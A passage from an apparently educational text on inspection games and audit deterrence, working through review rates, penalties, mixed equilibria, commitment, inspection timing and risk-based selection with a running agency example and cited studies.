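Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive a more general condition for an inspector who announces the test procedure in advance. Their model allows a false alarm to cost an honest party a different amount from F. If L is that amount, their condition translates into

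g ≤ r × (c × F − f × L).

A good appeals process lowers L. If wrongly condemned reporters could clear their names and lose only $10,000 in time and legal fees, the agency would need 254 reviews instead of 267. This works only if appeals do not also clear people who lied, since that would lower c.

Whether false alarms weaken deterrence depends on what the would-be liar could do instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a firm, such as a lender, that screens applicants and audits some of their claims. In their analysis of false alarms, an unqualified applicant can either cheat or stay away. A person who stays away can't be wrongly accused, so f drops out of the cheat's calculation and the condition is again g ≤ r × c × F. The agency's 1,000 reporters can't stay away, because everyone has to file. If its reports were voluntary grant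 applications and only unqualified people were tempted to lie, 250 reviews would be enough.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that audits beyond the deterrence level only harm honest applicants, because there are no cheats left to deter. If the firm keeps raising the audit rate, qualified people eventually stop applying.

With 267 reviews a year and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an honest reporter has about a 1.3% chance of being wrongly penalized in any one year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one wrongful penalty rises to about 13%, if the results are independent from year to year.

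### Repeated falsehoods

Independence makes repeated lying look very risky. If every false report has the same r and c, and the result for one has no bearing on the others, a person who files x false reports escapes every time with probability (1 − rc)^x. The chance that the agency catches at least one is

1 − (1 − rc)^x.

At a detection probability of 0.2, ten false reports give 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

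Despite that figure, a reporter who lies ten times still breaks even on average, as with a single lie, if the agency penalizes only the reports it proves false. The ten misreports gain $100,000, and the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × $50,000, which is also $100,000.

Repeating a false claim becomes unprofitable when catching one exposes the rest. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre, 2026) studies a program that gives digital tokens to people who complete a task, such as attending an event. A cheat can open many accounts and submit a false claim from each. The issuer audits claims at random during a waiting period before it releases the tokens, and it can link accounts through signs such as a shared device. If it catches one account, the cheat loses all the rewards and incurs a penalty.

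In one numerical example, the issuer audits each claim with probability 0.49 in each of eight periods, and an audit catches a false claim with probability 0.3, so the chance of catching a false claim in a single period is about 0.15. Over all eight periods, the issuer catches a single false claim with probability 0.72, and at least one of two linked false claims with probability 0.92. The possible reward grows in proportion to the number of accounts, but the chance of keeping it shrinks geometrically, so only a limited number of accounts are worth opening. If the accounts were not linked, a cheat who could profit from one could profit from any number.

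The same approach would help the invented agency, although Javarone and colleagues do not consider such a case. Suppose a company files several reports a year, the agency reviews one report in ten, and whenever it proves one falsehood, it reopens the company's other reports and proves the rest. On average, one misreport earns the company $6,000, two earn $4,640 in total, and three lose about $3,200. The agency can therefore discourage repeated lying with only 100 reviews a year, but a single lie is still profitable.

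This result depends on selecting reports separately. Suppose instead that the agency selected one company in four and reviewed every report from the selected companies. For a company with ten false reports, r would be 0.25 for each report and d would still be 0.2, so the average number of proven falsehoods would be two in both cases. But the agency would review either all ten reports or none, so the chance of at least one catch would be about 25% instead of 89%.

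### Misses that repeat

Reviewers' misses can also be correlated. Darapaneni and colleagues extend their example to three annual audits and calculate that the auditor catches a given deficient control with probability 1 − (1 − 0.32)^3, or 0.686. This is correct if the auditor draws a fresh sample every year and has the same 0.8 chance of seeing the deficiency whenever the control is sampled.

An average catch rate of 0.8 can also arise if the auditor's method always reveals four-fifths of deficiencies and never reveals the rest. One audit still gives a detection probability of 0.32, but three audits give 0.8 × (1 − 0.6^3), or 0.627, and no number of audits can raise the probability above 0.8. The table compares the formula used by Darapaneni and colleagues with this alternative, which they do not consider.

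| Number of audits | Every deficiency has a 0.8 chance of being seen | One-fifth are invisible to the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.686 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.979 | 0.795 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The two cases are indistinguishable after one audit and differ little after three, so an auditor with a short history could easily confuse them. In the second case, a deficient control that passes one inspection will pass every later one. Raising a single miss rate to a power is valid only if the rate stays the same at every stage. Avenhaus and Okada avoid this assumption in their model by multiplying the chance of a miss at each stage, given that all earlier stages missed, and allowing that chance to change.

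The share of false reports that reviews miss may rise above a fifth. If reporters learn what the method cannot detect, those who want to lie will choose that kind of falsehood. An average catch rate of 0.8, measured on past cases, would then be a poor guide to future ones. For a reporter who knows what the method misses, c is zero, and more reviews would not raise the chance of being caught.

More reviews of the same type can't catch errors that this type of review always misses, but a different method may. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that leaves items out of its accounts. An auditor who samples the recorded items will never find the omissions, however large the sample. In its standard, the PCAOB recommends sampling from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents when a company may have left out sales.

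Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with small discrepancies. The International Atomic Energy Agency's sampling plans assume that inspectors compare the reported and measured values of each selected item and investigate if the difference exceeds a limit. Someone who falsifies many items slightly may stay within the limit on every one. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines the benefit of adding a test on the combined differences. This test is better at revealing such falsification because discrepancies that each look like measurement error can add up to a total that is hard to explain by chance.

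### What each factor depends on

An agency with a budget for 250 reviews may not carry them out. Once reporters are honest, each review costs $1,000 and finds nothing, so the agency is tempted to stop. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) makes this point about a regulator that expects truthful reports, and concludes that audits must be enforceable commitments. Its result also requires fines that the regulator can collect and a reliable way to verify reports, because a promised review would not deter misreporting without them.

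Compared with the review probability, the catch rate depends much more on the reviewers and the evidence available to them. A reviewer may even find a falsehood and say nothing, perhaps to avoid a dispute, which benefits the misreporter as much as if the reviewer had missed it.

| Factor | What it requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Review probability (r) | Budget | The agency reviews too few reports |
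| | Selection rules | Reviews miss the groups where people lie |
| | Commitment | The agency cuts reviews when reports seem honest |
| Catch rate (c) | Records | Reviewers cannot prove what they suspect |
| | Skill | Reviewers overlook falsehoods in plain view |
| | Time | Reviewers stop before they reach the falsehood |
| | Willingness to report | Reviewers keep what they find to themselves |

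## Setting the review rate when reporters and reviewers react to each other

The agency in the running example needs to review a quarter of its reports to make misreporting unprofitable. So far, the agency has set the review rate and reporters have responded to it. But an agency that watches its costs will also respond to reporters, reviewing more when many reports are false and less when few are. An inspection game models both reactions.

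### Why neither side can settle on one choice

To build the game, we need the agency's gains and losses. Suppose that a misreport costs the agency the same $10,000 that the reporter gains, and that the agency recovers this money if it proves the misreport. The $40,000 fine goes to the national treasury, so it doesn't affect the agency's accounts. Let k be the cost of a review, $1,000, and b the amount the agency recovers from each proven misreport, $10,000. The table gives each side's average result from a single report.

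| | Agency reviews | Agency does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter lies | Reporter: −$30,000; agency: −$3,000 | Reporter: +$10,000; agency: −$10,000 |
| Reporter is honest | Reporter: $0; agency: −$1,000 | Reporter: $0; agency: $0 |

These figures already include the catch rate of 0.8. A liar who faces a review keeps $10,000 but loses an average of $40,000 (0.8 × $50,000). The agency loses $10,000 to the lie, recovers $8,000 on average and pays $1,000 for the review.

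If the agency reviews every report, everybody tells the truth, and the agency can then save $1,000 a report by not reviewing. If it stops reviewing, everybody lies, and it would gain $7,000 a report by reviewing again. In each of the four cells, one side would gain by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium in *pure* choices, meaning choices that each side makes with certainty.

This circle depends on the catch rate, c. As before, reviews can deter lying only if c is above 0.2. A review of a false report also has to recover more than it costs, which requires c × b > k, or a catch rate above 0.1. At a catch rate of 0.15, the circle breaks. Everybody lies, and the agency reviews every report because each review recovers $1,500 on average and costs $1,000. Below 0.1, everybody lies and the agency reviews no reports.

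### The mixed equilibrium

When the circle holds, the only equilibrium is mixed: the agency reviews a report with some probability r\*, and a share q\* of reports are false. Each number has to leave the other side with no reason to change. Reporters are indifferent at the deterrence threshold, so

r\* = g/(c × F) = $10,000/(0.8 × $50,000) = 0.25.

The agency is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when the cost of a review equals what it recovers on average, k = q × c × b, so

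q\* = k/(c × b) = $1,000/(0.8 × $10,000) = 0.125.

The agency's review rate does not depend on its own costs, and the share of reporters who lie does not depend on their gain and loss (except that b happens to equal g here). Most of the later argument follows from this odd feature of mixed equilibria.

Out of 1,000 reports, 125 are false. The agency reviews 250 reports, including about 31 of the false ones, and proves that 25 are false. It recovers the $250,000 lost on those 25, which equals the cost of the reviews, but loses $1 million on the other 100 misreports. Adding the $250,000 spent on reviews brings the net cost to $1.25 million, or $1,250 a report.

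Avenhaus found the same break-even property in his game between Munich's ticket inspectors and their passengers. In equilibrium, the rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine. The fines then exactly cover the inspectors' costs, and a passenger who sometimes dodges pays as much on average as one who always buys a ticket. According to Avenhaus, the actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the predicted rate. The break-even prediction fits less well, given the city treasurer's complaint about the inspectors' income.

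The next table shows how the agency's equilibrium moves when one figure changes and the rest stay put.

| Change | Review rate | Share of false reports | Detection probability | Agency's cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 | $1,250 |
| Loss if caught doubles to $100,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.10 | $1,250 |
| Catch rate halves to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $2,500 |
| Cost of a review doubles to $2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $2,500 |

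In every row the detection probability, r × c, equals g/F. If it were lower, all reporters would lie, and if it were higher, all would be honest, so the agency's reactions bring it back to g/F. A larger penalty halves the number of reviews but does not change the amount of lying. Halving the catch rate does more damage than in the earlier calculation. The agency reviews twice as many reports, which keeps a liar's risk at 0.2, but each review of a false report now recovers half as much on average, so twice as many reports have to be false before reviewing is worth the money.

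### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) used this property to attack the economics of crime. He noted that someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't depend on who goes out. But a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as given, because the police patrol more when people speed and less when they don't. He called mistaking the second kind of decision for the first the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone until he found a footprint. He named Becker and Stigler among those who had committed it.

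Tsebelis analyzed a game with the same structure as the agency's and proved that, in equilibrium, a heavier penalty leaves the frequency of violations unchanged and lowers the frequency of enforcement. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect. He accepted that violations may fall for a while after a penalty goes up. Suppose the agency's reporters learn that F has doubled to $100,000 while the agency still reviews a quarter of their reports. A lie now has an expected loss of $20,000, so they stop lying. The agency's reviews then find nothing, so it cuts them, and lying becomes profitable again once the review rate falls below one in eight.

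On this argument, someone who wants fewer violations should change the enforcers' payoffs. If the agency could do an equally good review for $500, the share of false reports would fall from 12.5% to 6.25%. A $10,000 bonus for each proven misreport would have the same effect, although paying reviewers for catches creates other problems.

Despite this criticism, Becker's inequality still describes one person's decision. A single reporter among 1,000 can't move the review rate and may as well treat it as fixed, but the agency reacts to reporters' combined behavior. Tsebelis pointed out that his equilibrium holds as long as people drift toward whichever option currently leaves them better off and the police respond, even if the public doesn't act as a body or think strategically.

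Tsebelis's empirical evidence was weak. He cited a 1978 review in which Daniel Nagin had found the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime, and took the lack of clear results as indirect support. But poor data could also hide a real effect. Tsebelis himself mentioned that legislators tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, which might obscure any deterrence.

### When penalties matter after all

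In the agency's game the fine goes to the treasury. If the agency kept it, each proven misreport would bring in $50,000 instead of $10,000, and the equilibrium share of false reports would be $1,000/(0.8 × $50,000), or 2.5%. Doubling the loss if caught would then halve both the review rate and the amount of lying. Kolokoltsov and colleagues have an equilibrium of this kind because their inspector earns the fine. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) also have one in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, where they use a tax game Luis Corchón published in 1992 to argue that Tsebelis was wrong to treat the two sides' payoffs as independent. A revenue agency collects what the evader pays, so a heavier fine gives it more reason to audit.

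They go too far in saying that the payoffs in such games cannot be independent. An agency may pass the fines it collects to someone else, and its staff may care more about their workload than about the treasury's income. In those cases Tsebelis's result holds, so it is worth knowing who benefits from a fine before raising it.

Chiarini and Marzano also describe a 1982 Italian law, known as "handcuffs to the dodgers," that made tax evasion a crime. It swamped prosecutors with hundreds of thousands of complaints, many about trivial or formal breaches. Most cases ran out of time, a long series of amnesties covered others, and hardly anyone went to prison. They blame the government's failure to enforce the penalty rather than the penalty's severity. The outcome somewhat resembles what Tsebelis predicted, since a harsher law ended with little enforcement, but the cause was overloaded courts rather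 than a lack of violations.

They also object to the idea that anybody randomizes. In a mixed equilibrium both choices leave a reporter equally well off, so the reporter has no reason to choose between them with exactly the right probabilities. They prefer an interpretation by the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which small private reasons decide each person's choice. One taxpayer may dislike audits a little more than another, and an auditor may know that a particular case would be tedious. Everyone makes a definite choice, but the choices look random to an outsider who can't see these reasons.

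This seems a better account of how people behave, but it weakens Tsebelis's argument less than Chiarini and Marzano suppose. As they acknowledge, the shares of people making each choice approach the mixed equilibrium as the private differences shrink. Even large differences among reporters need not change his conclusion. Suppose the discomfort of lying is equivalent to losing between $0 and $20,000, spread evenly across the agency's reporters. The agency is still indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing only when 12.5% of reports are false. This happens when it reviews about 19% of reports, because people whose discomfort is below $2,500 then lie. If F doubles, the agency reviews about 9%, and the same people lie.

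Differences among reporters can also make matters worse. Suppose, as before, that 900 of the 1,000 reporters would be honest without any reviews. Even if the other 100 all lie, a random review recovers only 0.1 × $8,000, or $800, on average and costs $1,000. An agency that judges each review only by what it recovers and costs will do none, so all 100 will lie, whatever the penalty.

Giving the agency finer choices than reviewing or not reviewing does undermine the result. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that in a game with simultaneous moves, the result holds only if the available policies are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. Both conditions can easily fail in the running example.

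Suppose first that the cost of reviewing a report is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that reporters don't know which reports are cheap to review. The agency starts with the cheapest. To review a quarter of the reports, it must be willing to spend up to $500 on each, which is worthwhile if 6.25% of reports are false. If the penalty F doubles, the agency needs to review only an eighth of the reports, so it spends up to $250 on each, and the share of false reports also halves, to about 3.1%.

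Suppose instead that every full review costs $1,000 again, but the agency can also do the $100 desk check, which catches 15% of false reports. With a loss of $50,000, the agency fully reviews about 77 reports and desk-checks the rest, and 13.8% of reports are false. This share is above 12.5% because a full review now has to be worth more than a desk check, rather than more than no review. Raising the loss to $60,000 changes the number of full reviews but not the share of false reports. Raising it to $100,000 makes full reviews unnecessary, because desk-checking two-thirds of the reports is enough, and the share of false reports drops to 6.7%.

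Tsebelis had anticipated games with more strategies. He argued that if such a game has no pure equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs doesn't change that player's mix of strategies unless it changes which strategies the player uses. But his theorem also requires the other player to keep using the same strategies. In the desk-check example, the reporters have the same two options throughout, but the agency changes which strategies it uses. Since most overseers can make reviews longer or shorter and choose cheaper cases first, the flat claim that penalties don't affect violations is hard to defend outside the two-by-two game.

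### An experiment with thieves and inspectors

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the two-by-two prediction with 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. The computer made half of them potential thieves and the other half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. Each round, it formed new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and an inspector for each.

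A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to find out whether the assigned person had stolen, and received 10 points if they had. Inspection never missed a theft, so the catch rate c was 1. A caught thief lost 6 points under the mild penalty or 25 under the harsh one. Everyone played 15 rounds under each penalty. One experiment started with the mild penalty and the other with the harsh one, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the penalty from that of practice.

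Inspectors' payoffs were the same under both penalties, which rules out the link between fines and rewards that Chiarini and Marzano rely on. The equilibrium theft rate was 5/10 (50%) under both penalties. The equilibrium inspection rate was 5/6 (83%) under the mild penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the harsh one.

The 5,880 decisions did not fit these predictions. Inspection fell when the penalty rose, as the theory implies, but by much less than the predicted drop from 83% to 20%. People inspected less than 83% of the time under the mild penalty and more than 20% of the time under the harsh one. Theft also fell, from more than half the time to less than half, and the penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection.

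The two halves of the result are consistent, because inspectors who keep inspecting too often under a harsh penalty make theft a bad bet, and thieves respond by stealing less. Rauhut and Junker ran computer simulations in which agents learned or decided with some random error, and concluded that punishment deters *because* people fall short of perfect strategic reasoning. Another possible explanation is that 15 rounds were too few for inspectors to adjust, given that each saw only the decision of the person they were matched with. Tsebelis allowed for a short-run drop in violations, and an experiment of this length can't show how long the short run lasts. For an overseer that sets its review budget once a year, 15 rounds of adjustment would take 15 years.

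### Announcing the rate first

In the game so far, neither side knows what the other has chosen. The inspector can do much better by moving first. Under *commitment*, or inspector leadership, the inspector announces a review rate it cannot change, and the reporters then choose. Maschler introduced this version of the game in 1966.

If the agency binds itself to a rate just above 0.25, every reporter does better by telling the truth. The agency pays for about 250 reviews and loses nothing to misreports, so its cost is $250 a report instead of $1,250. Reporters are no worse off, because lying gained them nothing on average in the mixed equilibrium. Since the review rate is almost the same in both games, the saving of $1 million a year comes from the binding announcement.

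von Stengel explains what happens at exactly 0.25, where a reporter is indifferent. In the equilibrium of the leadership game the reporter is honest, since otherwise the inspector could secure honesty by raising the rate by a negligible amount. In practice an agency would want more of a margin. If it announced 0.24, everybody in the example would lie, and its cost would jump to $8,320 a report. Actual reporters have different gains, so fewer of them would change their minds at once, but the costs are still lopsided. A rate of 0.30 costs only $50 a report more than the minimum and would still deter if the catch rate turned out to be 0.72 and not 0.8, or 0.70 for that matter.

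When the review rate is fixed, higher penalties deter misreporting, as Becker thought. If a law fixed the number of reviews at 100 a year, which gives a detection probability of 0.08, raising the loss from being caught above $125,000 would end misreporting.

Tsebelis maintained that his result also holds when the police move first. He argued that if they chose a rate above the equilibrium one, the public would stop violating, and the police would then want to cut the rate. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find that the result fails when the policymaker moves first. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the first mover can change the rate afterward. Tsebelis's police can, so they have announced a rate without committing to it.

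Leadership also fits better with how inspected parties behave. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, observes that they comply in the vast majority of cases and proposes analyzing deterrence with games in which the inspector makes a credible announcement in advance. In Avenhaus's arms-control game, where false alarms are possible, the state always violates with some probability if there is no announcement. If the inspector announces the false-alarm rate it will accept, and with it the chance of detection, there is an equilibrium in which the state complies.

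### Keeping the promise

A promise of reviews that deters misreporting is hard to keep, because once everyone has reported honestly, the agency could cancel the reviews, save $250,000 and lose nothing that year. Reporters who expect this won't believe the announcement, and both sides return to the mixed equilibrium.

An agency that deals with the same people every year has a reason not to cancel its reviews. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated this point in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, where Bianco argued that Tsebelis should have modeled repeated play. Suppose reporters would stop trusting the agency for good if it ever cancelled its reviews, and the mixed equilibrium would follow. Cancelling would save the agency $250,000 once and then cost it $1 million more every year, so only an agency that cared very little about the future would do it.

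The calculation assumes that reporters find out when the agency cancels reviews. But each reporter sees only whether the agency reviewed their own report, and one who went unreviewed learns almost nothing about the overall review rate. The calculation also assumes that whoever cancels the reviews will still be there to face the consequences, which is doubtful if the head of the agency is about to retire.

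An inspector who looks far ahead is not necessarily strict either. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) analyzed a single far-sighted inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be offenders. The 2008 working-paper version reported that such an inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one, so foresight does not replace a binding commitment to a review rate.

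A statute can partly commit the agency to a review rate. If the law requires it to review at least 25% of reports each year, its managers can't cancel those reviews on their own authority, and a court or legislature can enforce the requirement. Legislators can still repeal it, and they may well be tempted to after several years of expensive reviews that find nothing.

A ring-fenced budget, which the agency may spend only on reviews, reduces managers' temptation to cancel reviews. If unspent money goes back to the treasury, canceling a review saves the agency nothing. For the managers, k is then close to zero, and so is the equilibrium share of false reports, k/(c × b). The treasury still pays the $1,000, so whoever sets next year's budget is now the one tempted to cut reviews. But they decide in public and before reporters file, so reporters can anticipate a cut and the budget setters can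 anticipate its effects.

The third device is a lottery that outsiders can check. Von Stengel imagines an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide whether to inspect, and suggests that a treaty could set how often inspections happen and a public method of drawing them. The agency could number its reports and draw 250 of them in front of witnesses after the filing deadline. Anyone could then ask what happened to each one. A public draw also makes it harder for the agency's staff to favor or target particular people.

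These devices can be combined, but they fix only the review probability, not the catch rate. An agency that is reluctant to do its 250 required reviews can rush them. If rushed reviews catch 40% of falsehoods instead of 80%, the detection probability falls to 0.1 and misreporting becomes worthwhile, even though the agency completes every review it promised.

### Inspections spread over time

A fixed number of reviews creates a further problem when reporters can see how many the agency has used. In the classic case, from Dresher's 1962 memorandum, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the inspected party can count the visits and wants to violate once without being caught.

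In a simple example, an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. A violation is worth 1 to the inspected party if it escapes and −1 if the inspector catches it, while compliance is worth 0. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. If the inspector comes in the first period, the party can safely violate in the second. Otherwise, the inspection is certain to come in the second period, so the party complies then.

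Let x be the probability that the inspector uses the inspection in the first period. Violating at once succeeds with probability 1 − x and fails with probability x, so it is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. Waiting is worth x, because the party gains from it only if the inspection has already been used. The two are equal when x = 1/3, so the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection. The party also violates in the first period with probability 1/3, and its expected gain is 1/3.

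The inspector holds the inspection back twice as often as using it because it deters only while it is unused. A heavier penalty makes it more worthwhile to keep the inspection in reserve. With the agency's figures, including a catch rate of 0.8, violating at once is worth $10,000 − x × $40,000 and waiting is worth x × $10,000, where x is the probability of inspecting now. Setting these equal gives x = 0.2, which is lower than the one in three above.

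Von Stengel gives the solution for any number of periods. With Dresher's payoffs and one inspection in 12 months, the inspector should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and December with probability 2/13. The violator still expects to gain 11/13 of the value of a successful violation, so one visible inspection a year achieves very little.

Commitment helps here too, though less than in the single-period game. If the inspector in the two-period case commits to the probability of 1/3, the party complies while the inspection is unused and violates only after seeing it used. This lowers the chance of a violation from 5/9 to 1/3. The inspector never catches anybody, because every violation happens when no inspections are left.

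The remaining third disappears if the inspector stops working from a fixed number of inspections. Suppose that it tosses a coin in public at the start of each period and inspects if the coin lands heads, and that the party can't see the result before deciding. The inspector still makes one inspection a year on average. But violating now has an even chance of success in either period, whatever happened earlier, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and an inspection rate slightly above one-half makes the payoff negative. The drawback is an uneven workload, with two inspections in some years and none in others. Von Stengel proposes an overall frequency of this kind as an alternative to a fixed number. Keeping the fixed number and hiding the visits would also work, but few inspectors can visit a plant without its owner noticing.

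In Dresher's model the violator acts only once, but a company can falsify its reports repeatedly, and the inspector usually doesn't know how many false reports have already gone undetected. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained, the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain. An inspector can then follow the same schedule whether the other party plans one violation or ten. If the penalty is not proportional, the right schedule depends on violations the inspector has not seen.

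## Choosing which reports to review

Up to now the agency has drawn its reviews at random from all 1,000 reports. That suits cases where every reporter could gain the same $10,000. The agency can often deter more misreporting with the same number of reviews by choosing reports differently when some reporters could gain far more than others, or when it has some idea of who is lying. But reporters can learn any pattern in its choices and exploit it.

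### Equal chances for every report

Under uniform random selection, even someone who knows exactly how the rule works can't make a false report less likely to be chosen for review. A public draw also guards against favoritism.

The people with the most to gain from misreporting exploit this rule. Suppose 900 of the reporters could each gain $5,000 from a misreport, the other 100 could each gain $30,000, and anyone caught loses $50,000 in total. The deterrence threshold is 0.1 for the small misreports and 0.6 for the large ones. With a catch rate of 0.8, the agency must review one in eight of the first group and three in four of the second to deter them. Deterring everyone with a uniform rate therefore takes 750 reviews. With 125 reviews, the agency deters only the small misreports, and the 100 people with the most to gain still misreport.

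### Rates that follow the gain

If the agency can tell the two groups apart, it can set each group's review rate at that group's threshold. This takes 113 reviews for the small misreports and 75 for the large ones, a total of 188 instead of 750.

Assuming that everyone would otherwise lie, each review prevents c × F, or $40,000, of false gains in either group, but only if the agency reviews enough of the group to reach its threshold. A hundred reviews spread evenly over all 1,000 reports deter nobody. If the agency instead uses 75 of them on the second group, where the misreports are large, it stops 100 misreports worth $3 million and has 25 reviews left over.

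The rate should follow g/F rather than g alone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* mentions two actual penalty schedules. China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If the multiple is the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and a uniform rate is right. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. The fee matters less as the unpaid toll grows, so larger evasions need a higher rate.

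The agency can see what a report claims but not what its author would gain by lying, so it has to set review rates by the size of the claim. If the rate jumps at some amount, reporters will claim slightly less than that amount. Suppose the agency reviews three-quarters of claims above $20,000 and one-eighth of the rest. An entirely false claim of $19,000 then has an expected loss of only $5,000. A rate that rises smoothly avoids this problem. If it rises in exact proportion to the claim, splitting one large falsehood into several small ones doesn't help, because the chance of detecting each part shrinks only in proportion to the gain from it.

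### A model of benefit claims

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang analyze how an agency should set these rates when people claim benefits of different sizes. In their simplest example, half of the applicants qualify for a benefit of 1 and half for a benefit of 2. An audit always reveals a false claim, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher benefit loses 4.

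Let p be the share of high claims that the agency audits. An applicant who qualifies for the low benefit gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p on average by claiming the high benefit. The two are equal when p is 1/4, so auditing a quarter of the high claims removes the gain from lying. The agency audits no low claims, because nobody entitled to 2 would lie to get 1. With 1,000 honest applicants, 500 claim the high benefit and the agency does 125 audits. Auditing a quarter of all claims would take 250 audits and deter no more lies.

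With more than two benefits, the agency chooses the most that a lie should be worth, u, and audits each higher claim with probability

(benefit − u)/penalty.

Suppose there is also a benefit of 3, and being caught claiming it falsely costs 5. To hold the expected value of every lie to 1, the agency audits a quarter of the claims for 2 and two-fifths of the claims for 3. It may prefer to allow a larger value, u, which means fewer audits and more lies. In the paper's simulations, when most applicants qualify for the highest benefit, the agency does best to let the others claim it too, since deterring them would mean auditing many honest people.

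At a rate of exactly 1/4, applicants who qualify for the low benefit do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so any number of them might lie. Das, Yu and Zhang judge each policy by its *worst-case equilibrium*, which is the worst outcome for the agency among those in which no applicant could do better by changing their claim. In the example, a correct payment is worth 3 or 4 to the agency, a false one is worth nothing, and an audit costs 1. At a rate of 1/4, the agency's average net benefit per applicant is 1.875 if everyone is honest and 0.25 if all those tempted to lie do so. That rate therefore scores 0.25, while a rate slightly above it scores almost 1.875. There is no best rate, because the agency can always improve on a rate above 1/4 by moving closer to 1/4 without reaching it.

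Das, Yu and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, an agency gains nothing by looking at the claims first and auditing more if suspiciously many people claim the high benefit. There are so many applicants that no single claim affects the totals, so each applicant takes the audit rates as given. Any pattern of claims that can last under such a flexible policy can therefore also last under a fixed policy with the same rates. A flexible agency can still rule out patterns it dislikes, for instance by threatening to audit everyone if too many high claims arrive, but a fixed rate slightly above the threshold also does this.

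The proof assumes that penalties rise no faster than benefits in percentage terms and that the agency can carry out as many audits as it is willing to pay for. With a fixed budget, applicants can defeat the policy by lying in large numbers. Suppose the agency has money for exactly the 125 audits it needs when everyone is honest. If all 1,000 applicants claim the high benefit, it can audit only one in eight, so lying is profitable and nobody has a reason to stop. To prevent this, the budget must cover more than 250 audits, even though the agency will use only about half of them if the policy works.

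That result matters to any overseer with barely enough staff to handle reporters' normal conduct. It can occur if reporters merely expect many others to lie, even if they don't conspire.

The model treats evidence less realistically, because it assumes that audits are perfect. Das, Yu and Zhang leave imperfect audits to later work, but the correction is easy in the simplest example. With a catch rate of 0.8, the agency has to audit 31% of high claims instead of 25%.

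### Risk scores with a random minimum

A *risk score* is an estimate of how likely a report is to be false, based on the report's contents and its author's history. The agency can review the reports with the highest scores and a random sample of the rest, so every report has at least a small chance of review.

Suppose an auditor can review 250 of 1,000 reports. It reviews the 150 highest-scoring reports and draws another 100 at random from the remaining 850. If 40% of false reports are among the top 150, the review probability for a typical false report is 0.4 + 0.6 × 100/850, or about 0.47. That is nearly twice the 0.25 that would result from choosing all 250 at random.

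Reporters who know how the score works can do much better than that if they can keep a false report out of the top 150. Its review probability is then only 0.12, and its expected loss of $4,700 is less than half of the $10,000 gain. Without the random minimum, they would face no risk. To deter them, the minimum would have to reach 0.25, which would take about 213 reviews on top of the 150. Scores are therefore most useful when they rely on things that reporters can't easily change, such as records from other people, rather than on how the report itself looks.

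The random reviews also show the agency which kinds of falsehood its score misses. If the agency reviewed only high-scoring reports, it would find only the kinds it already suspected, and a new score based on those findings would miss the same kinds as the old one.

Scoring leads to more reviews and false alarms for honest people whose circumstances resemble those of liars. Das, Yu and Zhang mention the worry that governments using AI to approve or deny benefits could cut off thousands of eligible people on suspicion of fraud. They suggest using AI to flag a limited number of applicants for human auditors instead. An honest applicant with a wrong score would then face a review rather than lose the benefit, provided that the auditors don't simply defer to the score.

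### Closer review after a failed one

An overseer can also base the review rate on the results of earlier reviews. The economist Winston Harrington developed the theory behind this rule in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). His theory offers an explanation for a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency described in *Regulatory Dealing*. Firms comply a good part of the time, even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying.

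In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more closely than the other. Firms move between the groups according to what inspectors find. As *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* explains, a violation therefore brings closer scrutiny in future as well as an immediate fine.

The invented agency could apply the rule by reviewing 10% of reports from people in good standing and 20% from people on a watch list. Anyone it catches goes on the list and stays there until a review finds nothing wrong. Neither rate would deter a $10,000 misreport by itself, because that takes a review rate of 25%.

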